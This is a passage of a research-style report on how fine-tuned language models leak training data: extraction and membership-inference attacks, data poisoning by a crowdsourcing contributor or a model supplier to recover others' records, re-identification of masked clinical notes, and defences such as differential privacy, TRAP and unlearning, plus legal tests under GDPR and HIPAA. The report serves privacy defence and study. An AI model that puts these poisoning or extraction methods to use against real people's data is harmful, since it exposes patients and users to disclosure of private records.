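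The increase may come from the fine-tuning data rather than the models' earlier training. The generated emails contained over 60,000 pairs of names and addresses, and some of these may have been real, because the model that wrote them had also trained on the Enron emails. According to the paper's description of the data, the emails whose openings that model continued included the 1,000 test emails, so the fine-tuning set could have contained the answers.

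Better guessing may also explain some of the leakage. Akkus and colleagues fine-tuned OPT, which had never trained on the Enron emails and so had no memorized addresses from them to bring back, and its results also improved on some prompts. The study is good evidence that generated text is not automatically safe to train on, but it doesn't show how much of the leakage comes from revived memories.

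Akkus and colleagues also fine-tuned a larger Pythia model on legal questions and answers written by Llama 3, then ran membership inference on 200 court opinions, half of them from Pythia's original training data. Before fine-tuning, four attacks had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing. After fine-tuning, their best scores across 96 combinations of settings were between 0.73 and 0.87. These are best scores, so a typical developer's model would score lower, but every combination scored above the original model.

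### Fine-tuning that makes a model less discreet

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at withholding private information. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that can see a user's emails, files or past conversations at run time. The leaked details come from this material, not from the model's weights, but fine-tuning makes the leak more likely.

The researchers wrote 3,000 examples of office tasks in two versions. In one, the assistant uses whatever emails and files it finds relevant, while in the other it asks the user first. Neither version contains a privacy violation. They fine-tuned models on each version and tested them on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 situations in which an assistant has to decide whether to share information.

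Models trained on the first version gave 70.2% fewer correct answers on average than before. A model that started at 90% correct would fall to about 27%. For models trained to ask first, the drop was under 1.5%. On a second test, which checks whether a model brings up details from earlier conversations where they don't belong, the first group's scores fell by 15% on average.

Ordinary datasets had a smaller effect. For two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, the number of correct answers fell by:

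- 24.3% and 20.4% after training on conversations about emotional situations
- 17.1% and 18.9% after training on customer support chats
- 20.2% and 18.8% after training on code that prints out its internal variables
- at most 1.7% after training on school maths problems

Adding users' ages and similar facts to the emotional conversations increased the drop for GPT-4o mini from 24.3% to 33.3%, even though the replies never misused those facts. Scores on standard tests of safety and general knowledge barely changed after training on the emotional or customer support conversations, so a company that ran only those tests would miss the problem. If a business fine-tunes a support assistant on its own chats, the model may memorize customers' details, and it may also become more likely to mishandle the details of whoever is using it.

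### Tampered models and tampered data

Someone who supplies a model or contributes training data can increase leakage on purpose. The survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) describes work by Feng and Tramèr, who showed that a supplier can alter a pretrained model so that it later reveals which records a customer fine-tuned it on. This can happen even if the customer does nothing unusual. Getting models directly from a trusted developer reduces this risk.

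It doesn't help against a contributor who tampers with the data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied a company that collects fine-tuning examples from many users, one of whom wants to recover what the others wrote. This user doesn't know which model the company uses and later sees only its text output.

Adding 50 tampered examples to about 5,000 honest ones raised the share of other users' questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word from 2.38% to 8.84% for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters and a different dataset, the share rose from 1.90% to 5.85%. The lower figures are for the same models fine-tuned without tampering, so the models' general ability to write plausible questions does not by itself explain the increase.

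The study used questions about maths and coding, and didn't measure how much more often a tampered model would reveal names or diagnoses. But according to Furukawa and Oprea's summary of earlier work, Panda and colleagues found in 2024 that tampering with pretraining data can make a model leak more personal details from later fine-tuning.

Filtering the contributions caught few of the tampered examples. The best method that Furukawa and Oprea tried had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 would mean flagging every tampered example and no honest ones.

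## Defences and what they cost

An organisation can clean its records before training, change the training so that the model retains less of each record, or correct the finished model. Differential privacy gives the strongest guarantee but usually reduces accuracy the most. None of the defences tested so far stops every kind of leakage.

### What de-identification tools miss

De-identification keeps identifiers out of the training data only if software finds them. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, tested such software on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston, where trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. TiDE, a tool from Stanford, found 75.9% of them, missing about 13 per note. OpenMed, another purpose-built tool, found 80.1%, but three in ten of its redactions matched nothing the annotators had marked.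 Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model, had the best results overall and found 96.0%.

The comparison puts TiDE at a disadvantage because it normally uses a list of each patient's known identifiers, which the researchers withheld so that all the systems had the same input. On a second set of 49 notes from the same hospital, the difference in performance nearly disappeared.

Many of the missed identifiers mean something only locally, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, the name of a building or a staff pager number. They accounted for 61 of Sonnet's 211 misses. When the researchers named these categories in the prompt, Sonnet missed only 13 of the 61, but it also removed more clinical text that it should have kept.

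The annotators missed identifiers too. The language models redacted 414 items that nobody had marked, and an expert who checked 49 of them confirmed every one. A tool that finds 96% of the marked identifiers may therefore find a smaller share of all the identifiers in the notes. Any it misses stay in the training data, and a model fine-tuned on that data can memorize them.

### Identifying a patient from a masked note

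In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attacker could still identify patients after a tool had masked everything it recognised as an identifier. They used notes on heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. One network turned each masked note into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each patient's profile, which included birth date, address, sex and race. The researchers trained the two networks to give a high combined score to a note and profile from the same patient. The attacker then picked the patient whose profile scored highest with the note.

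The most effective of three masking tools, ClinicalBERT, removed over 20% of the text. The attack still matched 9% of the notes to the right patient in a database of several thousand people. Random guessing would be right less than 0.1% of the time.

About half of the correct matches on heavily masked notes came from combinations of ordinary details. In one case, nobody else in the database had the same age, sex and home city. Some of the other matches may have come from identifiers that the tool missed, so the 9% is not the rate for perfect de-identification.

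The rate is also higher than it would be for typical notes. For each patient, the researchers chose notes that contained as many profile details as possible, because an early version that took the first note had an accuracy of only 5%. The attacker also needs the patient profiles and tens of thousands of notes masked by the same tool, which few outsiders would have.

De-identification stops a model from learning the identifiers that the tool removes, but it leaves medical details in the notes, along with clues like those Jiang and colleagues used to predict a patient's borough. If a model reproduces a masked note, an attacker can try to match the note to a patient.

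Membership inference also remains possible after de-identification. Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not enough*, trained a classifier on 8,066 de-identified discharge summaries to assign diagnosis codes. An attacker who held a patient's note could infer whether it was in the training data with an AUROC of 0.79. The classifier was an older type of network, not a fine-tuned language model. The attack was also trained on notes already known to be in or out of the training data, so the result is close to a worst case.

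### Replacing real notes with synthetic ones

The same team trained the classifier on synthetic notes. Software extracted key phrases from each real note, and GPT-3.5 wrote a new note that used them in the same order. With 4,033 notes, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.69 to between 0.66 and 0.68.

The gain in privacy was just as small. The attacker's advantage (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) fell from 0.37 to between 0.32 and 0.35. This is unsurprising because each synthetic note repeated the distinctive phrases of one real patient. Using a quarter as many phrases reduced the advantage by only a further 0.03 with one version of GPT-3.5 and 0.01 with another.

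Synthetic notes of this kind change the wording but can preserve a rare combination of diagnoses. Membership inference also remains almost as effective. Breaking the link to individual patients requires a generator that has learned little from any one of them, and differential privacy can be used to train such a generator.

### Keeping identifiers out of the loss

Another approach leaves the identifiers in the text but never trains the model to predict them. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (Boutet et al., 2025) describes a method that first lists the words to protect. Name-detection software finds the direct identifiers, and a program adds every word that occurs in only one patient's records. The model still reads these words as context, but they don't count towards the loss. In the note about Elena Marsh, the loss would exclude "Marsh", and also "bictegravir" if no other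 patient took that drug.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT and a small GPT-2 on hospital discharge summaries and measured the share of protected words that the models never predicted. After 64 passes over the data, this share was 66% for an ordinary BERT and about 98% for one trained with the new method. For GPT-2, replacing the direct identifiers with "X" before training kept only about 80% of the protected words from appearing, because the model still learned the rare ones. The new method did up to 20% better.

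With the new method, GPT-2's text overlapped with the real reports about as much as it did when the identifiers had been replaced. An unprotected model scored about 15% higher after 32 passes. Some of that advantage probably comes from memorization, because copying the reports raises the overlap score.

The method can miss combinations of common words that identify a patient. Many patients are retired and many are divers, but "retired diver" may describe only one. When the list contained only single words, the models still produced two-word sequences unique to one patient. Adding sequences of up to three words to the list largely solved this.

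This defence also leaves sensitive facts that several patients share. If two patients have HIV, the word "HIV" stays in the loss, and the model can learn to write it after a description of either patient. Membership inference on BERT barely changed, with an AUROC of 0.59 compared with 0.61 for the unprotected model, though the attack was weak against both. Names that serve only as context can still affect the weights, but Szep and colleagues' tests suggest that an attacker recovers very few of these names.

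### What differential privacy guarantees

Because differential privacy limits the effect of every record, whatever it contains, nobody has to find the identifiers first. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by a single record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding a record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Researchers call ε the privacy budget. Developers usually set δ to one divided by the number of records, or lower.

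Suppose a model trained without Elena Marsh's note would reveal her diagnosis with 1% probability, because it can infer it from similar patients. Ignoring δ, adding her note can raise this to at most 2.7% at ε = 1 and 7.4% at ε = 2. At ε = 8, the multiplier e^ε is 2,981, which puts the limit above 100%, so it rules nothing out in this case.

Actual leakage is often far below the limit. Even at ε = 8, Lukas and colleagues' attack recovered only about 3% of the names in court cases. But such results measure only particular attacks, and a better attack could recover more. The guarantee for a small ε covers all attacks, including those not yet invented. It also still holds after later training, as long as that training doesn't use the private records again.

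The guarantee doesn't cover what a model learns from many records together, so an attacker could still guess facts about a patient from similar patients or learn secrets about the training set as a whole.

### Clipping and noise, step by step

Developers usually enforce the guarantee with a method called DP-SGD, which changes each training step as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of records.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each record. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per trainable weight, that shows how to change the weights to make the record more probable.
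3. Shrink any gradient whose length ‖g‖ exceeds a limit C, using g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
4. Add up the gradients, add random noise with a standard deviation of σC to every number in the total, and divide by the batch size.
5. Update the weights, record how much of the privacy budget the step has used, and repeat.

For a model with only two weights and a limit of C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4) from Elena Marsh's note has length 5, so clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8). A note made up of stock phrases might have a gradient of (0.3, 0.4), whose length is 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. With σ = 1, the noise added to each number in the total is typically about as large as her whole contribution, so it is hard to tell from the noisy total whether her note was in the batch.

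Clipping most limits what a model learns from surprising text, such as a stranger's phone number. Descriptions of rare diseases are also surprising, so clipping limits what the model learns from them too, even though a clinic may want it to learn about those diseases.

The noise goes into the total once per batch, so a larger batch spreads it over more records. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) describes very large batches and a large enough dataset as essential for a useful model. A small clinic may have too few notes for either.

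### Protecting a record or a person

The guarantee applies to one unit of data, and the developer chooses the unit. VaultGemma, Google's differentially private language model, uses sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a long document can span several units. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* used whole documents as the unit for fine-tuning, to reflect cases where each document belongs to a different person.

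Patients usually have more than one document. If Elena Marsh has 12 notes and each is a separate unit with ε = 1, removing her from the dataset means removing 12 units. Each can contribute a factor of e, so the limit for all her notes together is e¹², or about 163,000. Patients with the longest medical histories get the weakest protection, and a diagnosis that doctors copy from note to note can build up in the model.

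*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) studies the stricter alternative, in which two datasets differ by everything one person contributed. Training can enforce this by combining all of a patient's gradients before clipping them, so that a patient with 12 notes has no more influence than a patient with one. This shrinks the patient's share of the training signal, which usually lowers accuracy.

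Per-person protection does not fully cover details about one person that appear in another's records. For example, a note about Elena Marsh's daughter might say that her mother has HIV, and that sentence counts as the daughter's data.

### Accuracy on clinical text

*How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) compared three ways of using differential privacy to train a one-billion-parameter Llama model to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The training set had 44,778 notes. LoRA fine-tuning without differential privacy gave an F1 score of 0.52. The table shows the scores with differential privacy.

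| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model directly with DP-SGD | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Train on synthetic notes from a private generator | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Learn from two larger private models | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The last method used two larger models, one to generate synthetic notes and the other to score how well each code fitted them. The smaller model was then trained on these notes and scores, and never on real notes. Each larger model used half of the privacy budget, which probably explains the poor result at ε = 2. Training took 38 to 49 hours, compared with three hours for LoRA without differential privacy.

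Even the best private model lost more than a third of the F1 score, while the AUROC of membership inference fell from 0.57 to about 0.50. The measured benefit is small because the attack was barely better than chance without the defence. An organisation would accept the lower F1 score for the guarantee against stronger attacks rather than for this small improvement.

Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller loss in *Learning to Diagnose Privately*. They fine-tuned small BERT models on 20,883 chest X-ray reports to detect 14 findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture. The F1 score was 0.96 with ordinary full fine-tuning, 0.90 with LoRA and no privacy noise, and 0.89 with LoRA and noise at ε = 10. Switching to LoRA lowered the score more than adding the noise did.

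The two sets of scores aren't comparable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' score also counts findings correctly marked as absent, which is the easier and more common case, and the labels came from another program. An ε of 10 is also a weak privacy guarantee. The paper's noise formula depends only on ε, whereas standard accounting also uses δ and the number of training steps, so the true privacy budget is uncertain.

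### Identifiers in a private model's output

In *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026) checked whether differentially private models still write real identifiers. They fine-tuned three models on 1,304 clinical notes and had each model write synthetic notes from key phrases with the identifiers removed. The table shows how many real notes, averaged over three runs, had an identifier reappear in the synthetic note based on them.

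| Model | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 32 | 30 | 29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 13 | 16 | 19 | 25 |
| GPT-2 Large | 15 | 20 | 28 | 49 |

Differential privacy clearly reduced leakage from GPT-2, but the share of requested phrases that appeared in its notes also fell, from 24% to about 5%. It made almost no difference for Llama 3.1. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that much of the leakage is inherent in fine-tuning and that the notes would not meet HIPAA's standard for de-identification.

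The legal point stands, but the study doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the remaining leakage. It reports no results for the models before fine-tuning, and the identifiers it counted include ages, dates and cities, which a model can guess. The definition of differential privacy even gives a minimum for how many notes would have been affected anyway. At ε = 1, training on a note can raise the chance of a match by a factor of at most 2.72, plus δ, which adds up to one note across the dataset:

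(27 − 1) / 2.72 ≈ 10

So, on average, at least ten of the 27 matches would have occurred even if the model had not trained on the note in question. Some could be guesses, and others could come from the same patient's other notes, since the collection has several notes for most patients and the guarantee covered only one sequence of text at a time.

### TRAP: penalising what only one record supports

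Clipping treats all surprising text alike. TRAP, which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues introduced in September 2026, tries to separate private details from useful patterns. It uses the same split-half comparison as their measure of memorization. A reference model trains on one half of the records in the ordinary way, and the model for release trains on the other half, with this loss for each token:

loss = −log p + w × max(0, log p − log p_ref − τ)

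Here p is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the correct token, p_ref is the probability that the reference model assigns to it, w is the penalty's strength and τ is a threshold, usually zero.

The penalty depends on how the two models' probabilities differ, so nobody has to mark which words are private. If both models give "Toledo" the same probability after the area code 419, there is no penalty. In the earlier example, where "Marsh" was 1,000 times as probable in the model trained with Elena Marsh's note, the penalty is 6.9w. With w = 1, the penalty exactly cancels the ordinary push to make "Marsh" more probable, and with a larger w, training pushes its probability back down.

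Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested TRAP on the student essays and medical cases from their study of memorization. They used the highest of four memorization scores for each model. TRAP removed most of the memorization while keeping nearly the same prediction quality as an undefended model. With a stronger penalty, memorization fell to the level of an untrained model. Differential privacy reached that level only by giving up most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Most of the other training adjustments they tried barely reduced memorization.

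TRAP also worked on the 20 secret numbers hidden among 2,000 job-application examples, where stopping training early had failed. It brought memorization close to the untrained level while raising the average loss per token by only a few thousandths. On the essays, LoRA alone did about as well as TRAP, and the two together did best. The medical and job-application tests used only 20 training records each, so small differences between the best methods could be due to chance.

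TRAP offers no guarantee against leakage. The researchers haven't tested it against an attacker who trains comparison models to look for the traces it leaves. The released model also learns from only half the records, although TRAP still beat the other defences when they used all the records.

A clinic using TRAP would have to split its data by patient. If Elena Marsh had notes in both halves, the reference model could learn her diagnosis too, and the penalty would disappear. The clinic would also have to keep the reference model private, because that model is trained without protection. Like differential privacy, TRAP doesn't remove patterns that many records share, so the protected model could still infer a patient's condition from similar patients.

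### Correcting the model after training

Szep and colleagues compared differential privacy with three methods that target names directly:

- *Unlearning* takes the fine-tuned model and trains it to give lower probabilities to selected names.
- *Regularization* applies the same pressure during fine-tuning, in alternation with the normal task.
- *Preference training* shows the fine-tuned model two versions of a passage, one with the personal details and one with masks in their place, and trains it to prefer the masked one.

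The table gives the one-billion-parameter Llama model's results on the German discharge summaries, using the same true-prefix tests as before. All results except the base model's are averages over repeated training runs.

| Model | Task score | Any name in the dataset | Any name, first letter given | Right name, first letter given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.523 | 1,940 | 9,638 | 25 |
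| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.719 | 1,562 | 9,835 | 46 |
| Differential privacy | 0.701 | 327 | 7,013 | 27 |
| Unlearning | 0.700 | 1,631 | 10,066 | 29 |
| Preference training | 0.721 | 1,343 | 6,930 | 31 |

Szep and colleagues report that differential privacy cut matches to any name in the dataset by over 60%, and in these averages the drop is 79%. When the attacker had the first letter, differential privacy cut correct names by about 40%, unlearning by 36% and preference training by 32%. The base model, which had never trained on these summaries, produced 25 matches, so the defences had removed most of what fine-tuning added. The researchers nevertheless see the remaining matches as a sign that much leakage persists.

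Regularization backfired in a single run, raising the number of correct names from one to 2,006 without the first letter, though these were only 17 different names repeated many times.

Differential privacy did worse when the attacker drew 32 random samples for each name. In single runs, the attacker found 91 correct names, compared with 71 after ordinary fine-tuning and 82 for the base model. Unlearning and preference training reduced the count to 43 and 42. Both could fall below the base model's count because they discourage the model from writing any names, including those it would have guessed correctly by chance.

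After preference training, the differentially private model still had few matches to any name (155), but random sampling found 107 correct names, and the task score was lower than with preference training or differential privacy alone.

The paper describes differential privacy as unstable to train because it often needed larger batches, higher learning rates and more time. Yet the task scores of models trained with it varied the least between repeated runs in the table. These findings could both be true if good settings are hard to find but reliable once found. The post-training methods were quicker and less sensitive to their settings, but their results varied more between runs.

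How much differential privacy reduced performance also depended on the dataset. On the 2,553 pathology reports, it lowered the F1 score from 0.86 to 0.55, while unlearning lowered it to 0.72. None of the methods changed leakage much on these reports, because the models had produced so few correct names without them.

Preference training worked best on the largest model tested, which had eight billion parameters. Matches to any name fell from 5,469 to 18, and correct names under random sampling fell from 226 to 14, while the task score fell from 0.74 to 0.70. With differential privacy, there were 1,177 matches to any name and 264 correct names under random sampling. Each result comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

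Preference training changes what a model tends to write, but doesn't necessarily remove a name from the weights. Chen and colleagues' Janus experiments showed that a model that has stopped producing a detail can recover it after a little more training. Li and colleagues' attack failed against one unlearning method, but Szep and colleagues didn't test whether further fine-tuning would bring back the names in their models. An organisation that releases the weights should therefore not rely on these methods alone.

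Both post-training methods also need examples of the names or other details to suppress. The unlearning test targeted one set of names but measured leakage of others, so it may understate how well the method protects targeted names. In practice, an organisation would find the names to target with the same kind of software it uses for de-identification. Neither method would hide a diagnosis unless someone had also marked it as private.

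## Commercial services, known incidents and legal tests

Most of the evidence on leakage comes from models that researchers trained themselves and could inspect. Many companies fine-tune through a commercial service, where the developer keeps the weights and the customer uses the model through an interface. Researchers have published much less about leakage from these models, even though how much a model leaks can affect whether privacy law applies to it.

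### The 2023 attack on GPT-3

In *Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?*, Sun, Zemour and colleagues (2023) describe what they believed was the first public extraction attack on a model fine-tuned through a commercial service. They used the Enron emails and a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since withdrawn. OpenAI didn't disclose which weights its service trained or whether it used any privacy protection, so the team could study only the model's output.

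In the first test, the model learned to sort emails into seven folders. It normally wrote only a folder name, but it wrote free text when the researchers left out the marker that had ended every training prompt. They sent it 1,800 prompts, half of them empty and half random snippets from the web. They also queried the original GPT-3 the same number of times and discarded any details that it produced too. This left 257 details that matched the emails, or about 4% of all the details in them. Only about one in 40 of the details the model wrote matched.

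Of the 257, 51 were names of people. The others were 92 organisations, 28 countries, states or cities, three buildings or streets, 28 sums of money and 55 other numbers, such as dates. These included KPMG, C-SPAN and the Houston Astrodome. The original GPT-3's training data almost certainly mentioned all three, as well as Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, whose name was among the 51. Fine-tuning made the model write about Enron, so it may have produced names that the original model had already learned but did not happen to produce in 1,800 general queries.

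In the second test, the model learned from 149 emails to draft an email from its subject line. The researchers requested five drafts for each subject. The drafts for subjects from the training data contained 236 details from the training emails, or 27.8% of the total. The drafts for 255 subjects the model had never seen contained 223, or 26.3%.

Sun and colleagues conclude that people using such a tool to write new emails would probably come across other people's details. But if the model had mainly been recalling particular emails, the original subject lines should have helped more. Many of the matches may be details that recur throughout Enron's emails, and the team did not test how many the original GPT-3 could guess. The unseen subjects also had 1.7 times as many drafts, which gave them more chances of a match.

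The precision figures show some sign that the model recalled training data. In the paper's table, 13.2% of the details written for training subjects were genuine, compared with 5.7% for unseen subjects. The paper's text reverses these numbers, but the table is more plausible because it implies a similar number of details per draft in both groups.

### What fine-tuning services expose now

OpenAI is closing the self-serve fine-tuning service that Sun and colleagues attacked. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will work until OpenAI shuts down those models on 14 January, although some customers may be able to arrange longer access. Anyone can still fine-tune an open model such as Llama or Qwen.

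What an attacker can do depends on what the interface returns:

| What the attacker has | Attacks this allows |
|---|---|
| Text only | Collecting details from generated text, asking the same question repeatedly, reading a diagnosis from a generated note, estimating how many patients have a condition |
| The likeliest next tokens and their probabilities | Ranking candidate answers; COVA's search, if the interface can continue a partial answer |
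| The probability of any text the attacker supplies | Exposure tests, Lukas and colleagues' reconstruction, likelihood-ratio tests and most membership inference |
| Permission to train the model further | Restoring details that the model has stopped producing |
| The weights | All of these |

OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o has let developers see the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which is as many as Furukawa and Oprea's COVA needs. But COVA also has to choose the start of an answer, such as "12/3", and see what the model would write next. Chat interfaces often make this harder because they start every reply from the beginning. They also tend to give probabilities only for text the model wrote, so an attacker can't submit a patient's note and get its probability.

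A company's customers usually have less access to a model than the company itself. Someone using a clinic's chatbot sees only text, often shaped by the clinic's own instructions and filters. Employees who can query the model directly may also see probabilities, and anyone allowed to train it further could try an attack like the one Chen and colleagues ran on GPT-3.5.

### Reported incidents

There appears to be no well-documented case of a deployed model revealing a real person's details from its fine-tuning data to an outsider. Most reported AI data leaks happened in other ways. In March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that a database of chats with DeepSeek's models was open to anyone on the internet. Neither leak came from a model's weights. Prompt leakage, in which a model repeats a confidential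 document or hidden instructions from its input, does not come from the weights either.

The closest case may be Iruda, a South Korean chatbot. Its developer, Scatter Lab, withdrew it in January 2021 after users reported replies containing what looked like real names and addresses. Scatter Lab had built the chatbot from people's private messages, and the country's privacy regulator fined the company that year. But Iruda selected its replies from a store of about 100 million real messages, so it could reveal an address without the model having memorized it.

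*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023) reports that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a word endlessly, eventually wrote out passages of its training text, some with real people's contact details. The passages matched public web text, which suggests they came from pretraining rather than fine-tuning on private records.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that such leaks don't happen. A user who sees a stranger's phone number in a chatbot's reply can't easily tell whether the model invented it. The number's owner will probably never see the reply. The company could check the reply against the model's training data, but has little reason to publish the result.

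Many fine-tuned models have had no outside testing. OpenAI launched self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. With so many in use, the lack of reported leaks is some evidence that ordinary users do not often receive recognisable private details. It is much weaker evidence about what an attacker could extract if they already knew a patient's name and last appointment.

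### When a model counts as anonymous in the EU

The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable people. It does not apply to running an anonymous trained model, but it still covers any personal data that users type in. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, explained how to judge whether a model is anonymous in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion guides regulators, who still have to decide each case.

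Two likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data:

- that someone extracts their personal data directly from the model, including by statistical methods
- that someone obtains it by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident

When deciding whether a model is anonymous, regulators must consider every means of identifying people that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time, available technology and other information they could obtain. A low average leakage rate is therefore not enough if a few patients are badly exposed. A model designed to supply personal data from its training set can't be anonymous, so a support assistant trained to answer questions about named customers from memory would not qualify.

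The EDPB sets no numerical threshold. It advises regulators to check whether the company tested the model against known attacks, including membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction. It cautions that passing shows resistance only to the attacks tested. An internal model may need less testing than a public one. The company should record who ran the tests, when, how and with what results. If those records don't convince the regulator, the regulator can find that the company failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

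The opinion does not cover the GDPR's special rules on sensitive data. These rules prohibit using health data unless an exception applies, so a hospital needs an exception to train on identifiable notes, even if the finished model reveals none of that data.

### The draft guidelines of 2026

In July 2026, the EDPB adopted draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) to update the 2014 guidance on which the opinion relied. The public could comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data is safely anonymous if it passes three tests: no record is unique, nobody can link it to other data about the same person, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about an individual from it. Data that fails any test needs further analysis but may still be anonymous.

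For the third test, the draft recommends the same kind of comparison that researchers use to measure leakage. If a conclusion about a person would also follow without that person's records, it comes from what is true of people in general; otherwise, the model contains information relating to that person.

The EDPB's position is thus close to that of Bun and colleagues, who argue that inference from general patterns is not a breach. In one of the draft's examples, a bank learns from old loan records which kinds of borrower tend to default, then predicts that a new applicant will. The old records don't become personal data about the applicant as a result, but the prediction is personal data, so the GDPR still covers what the bank does with it. This addresses part of Mühlhoff's concern.

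In another example from the draft, someone uses a dataset to infer the salaries of a company's staff and gets one right by luck, but can't tell which one. The EDPB does not count this as a successful attack, because the attacker can't treat that employee differently from the others. Furukawa and Oprea's results for email addresses partly resemble this case, unless the attacker can easily check the model's guesses.

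### Changes to EU law since the opinion

The definition of personal data on which the opinion depends has not changed. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced on 21 October 2026 that it had agreed its own position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council would keep the existing definition, add rules on pseudonymised data (data with names replaced by codes) and allow some use of sensitive data for training AI, with safeguards.

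*EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) describes an earlier compromise stating that pseudonymised data is not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the people in it. Such a rule could help a company that receives coded hospital records for fine-tuning without the key to the codes. It wouldn't settle whether people who later use the model could identify a patient.

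None of these changes is law yet. The Council can't begin negotiations until the European Parliament has agreed its position. On 17 November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes as planned in its *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage.

### Applying the anonymity test to one model

When prompted with appointment details, the model that Ronaghi and colleagues tested disclosed 58 of 101 abortions, though much of that success depended on the patients' own notes. The attack needed only text output. If a European clinic had trained the model and outsiders could query it, a relative who knew the appointment details could try the same attack.

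On these results, the model would probably fail the second part of the EDPB's test. Before deciding, a regulator would still need to know:

- who can query the model, whether they can write prompts in the format of the clinic's notes, and whether anyone outside could obtain the weights
- whether the clinic uses the version tested or one trained differently
- how often disclosures would be right among the clinic's actual patients
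- whether the model would disclose the same abortions if the clinic removed those patients' notes and retrained it, because the matched groups show only an average effect

If only doctors who can already open the patients' files use the model, it reveals little new to them. The regulator would still have to consider leaks, staff misuse and hacking. The clinic would also have to treat its original notes as personal data, whatever the outcome.

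### How HIPAA applies to trained models

The HIPAA privacy rule has no separate provision on trained models, so how it applies to a model depends first on the notes used to train it. A hospital may train freely on notes that it has de-identified under section 164.514 of the regulations, but running de-identification software doesn't guarantee that the notes meet that standard.

A hospital may use identifiable notes for certain purposes, such as improving its own care, without asking patients. It can hire a company to fine-tune a model on the notes under a written agreement that limits what the company does with them. Using the notes for research generally requires the patients' permission or a waiver from a review board.

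HIPAA's definition of protected health information (PHI) covers identifiable health information in any form or medium, so if a hospital's model trained on identifiable notes correctly states that a named patient has HIV, that output is PHI. HHS does not appear to have published guidance on whether the model's weights are also PHI. Until it does, a cautious hospital would protect the weights as if they were PHI.

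Safe Harbor doesn't suit model weights well because nobody can search them for names and delete each one. The expert route is more suitable, since an expert could use attack results as evidence. The expert would have to conclude that there is only a very small risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient, even by combining the model with other reasonably available information. HHS has set no numerical limit for "very small".

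This test focuses on anticipated recipients, so it is narrower than the EU's, which can also cover hackers and other unintended users. A model might therefore pass if only a few trained staff will use it, but fail if it will be released to the public.
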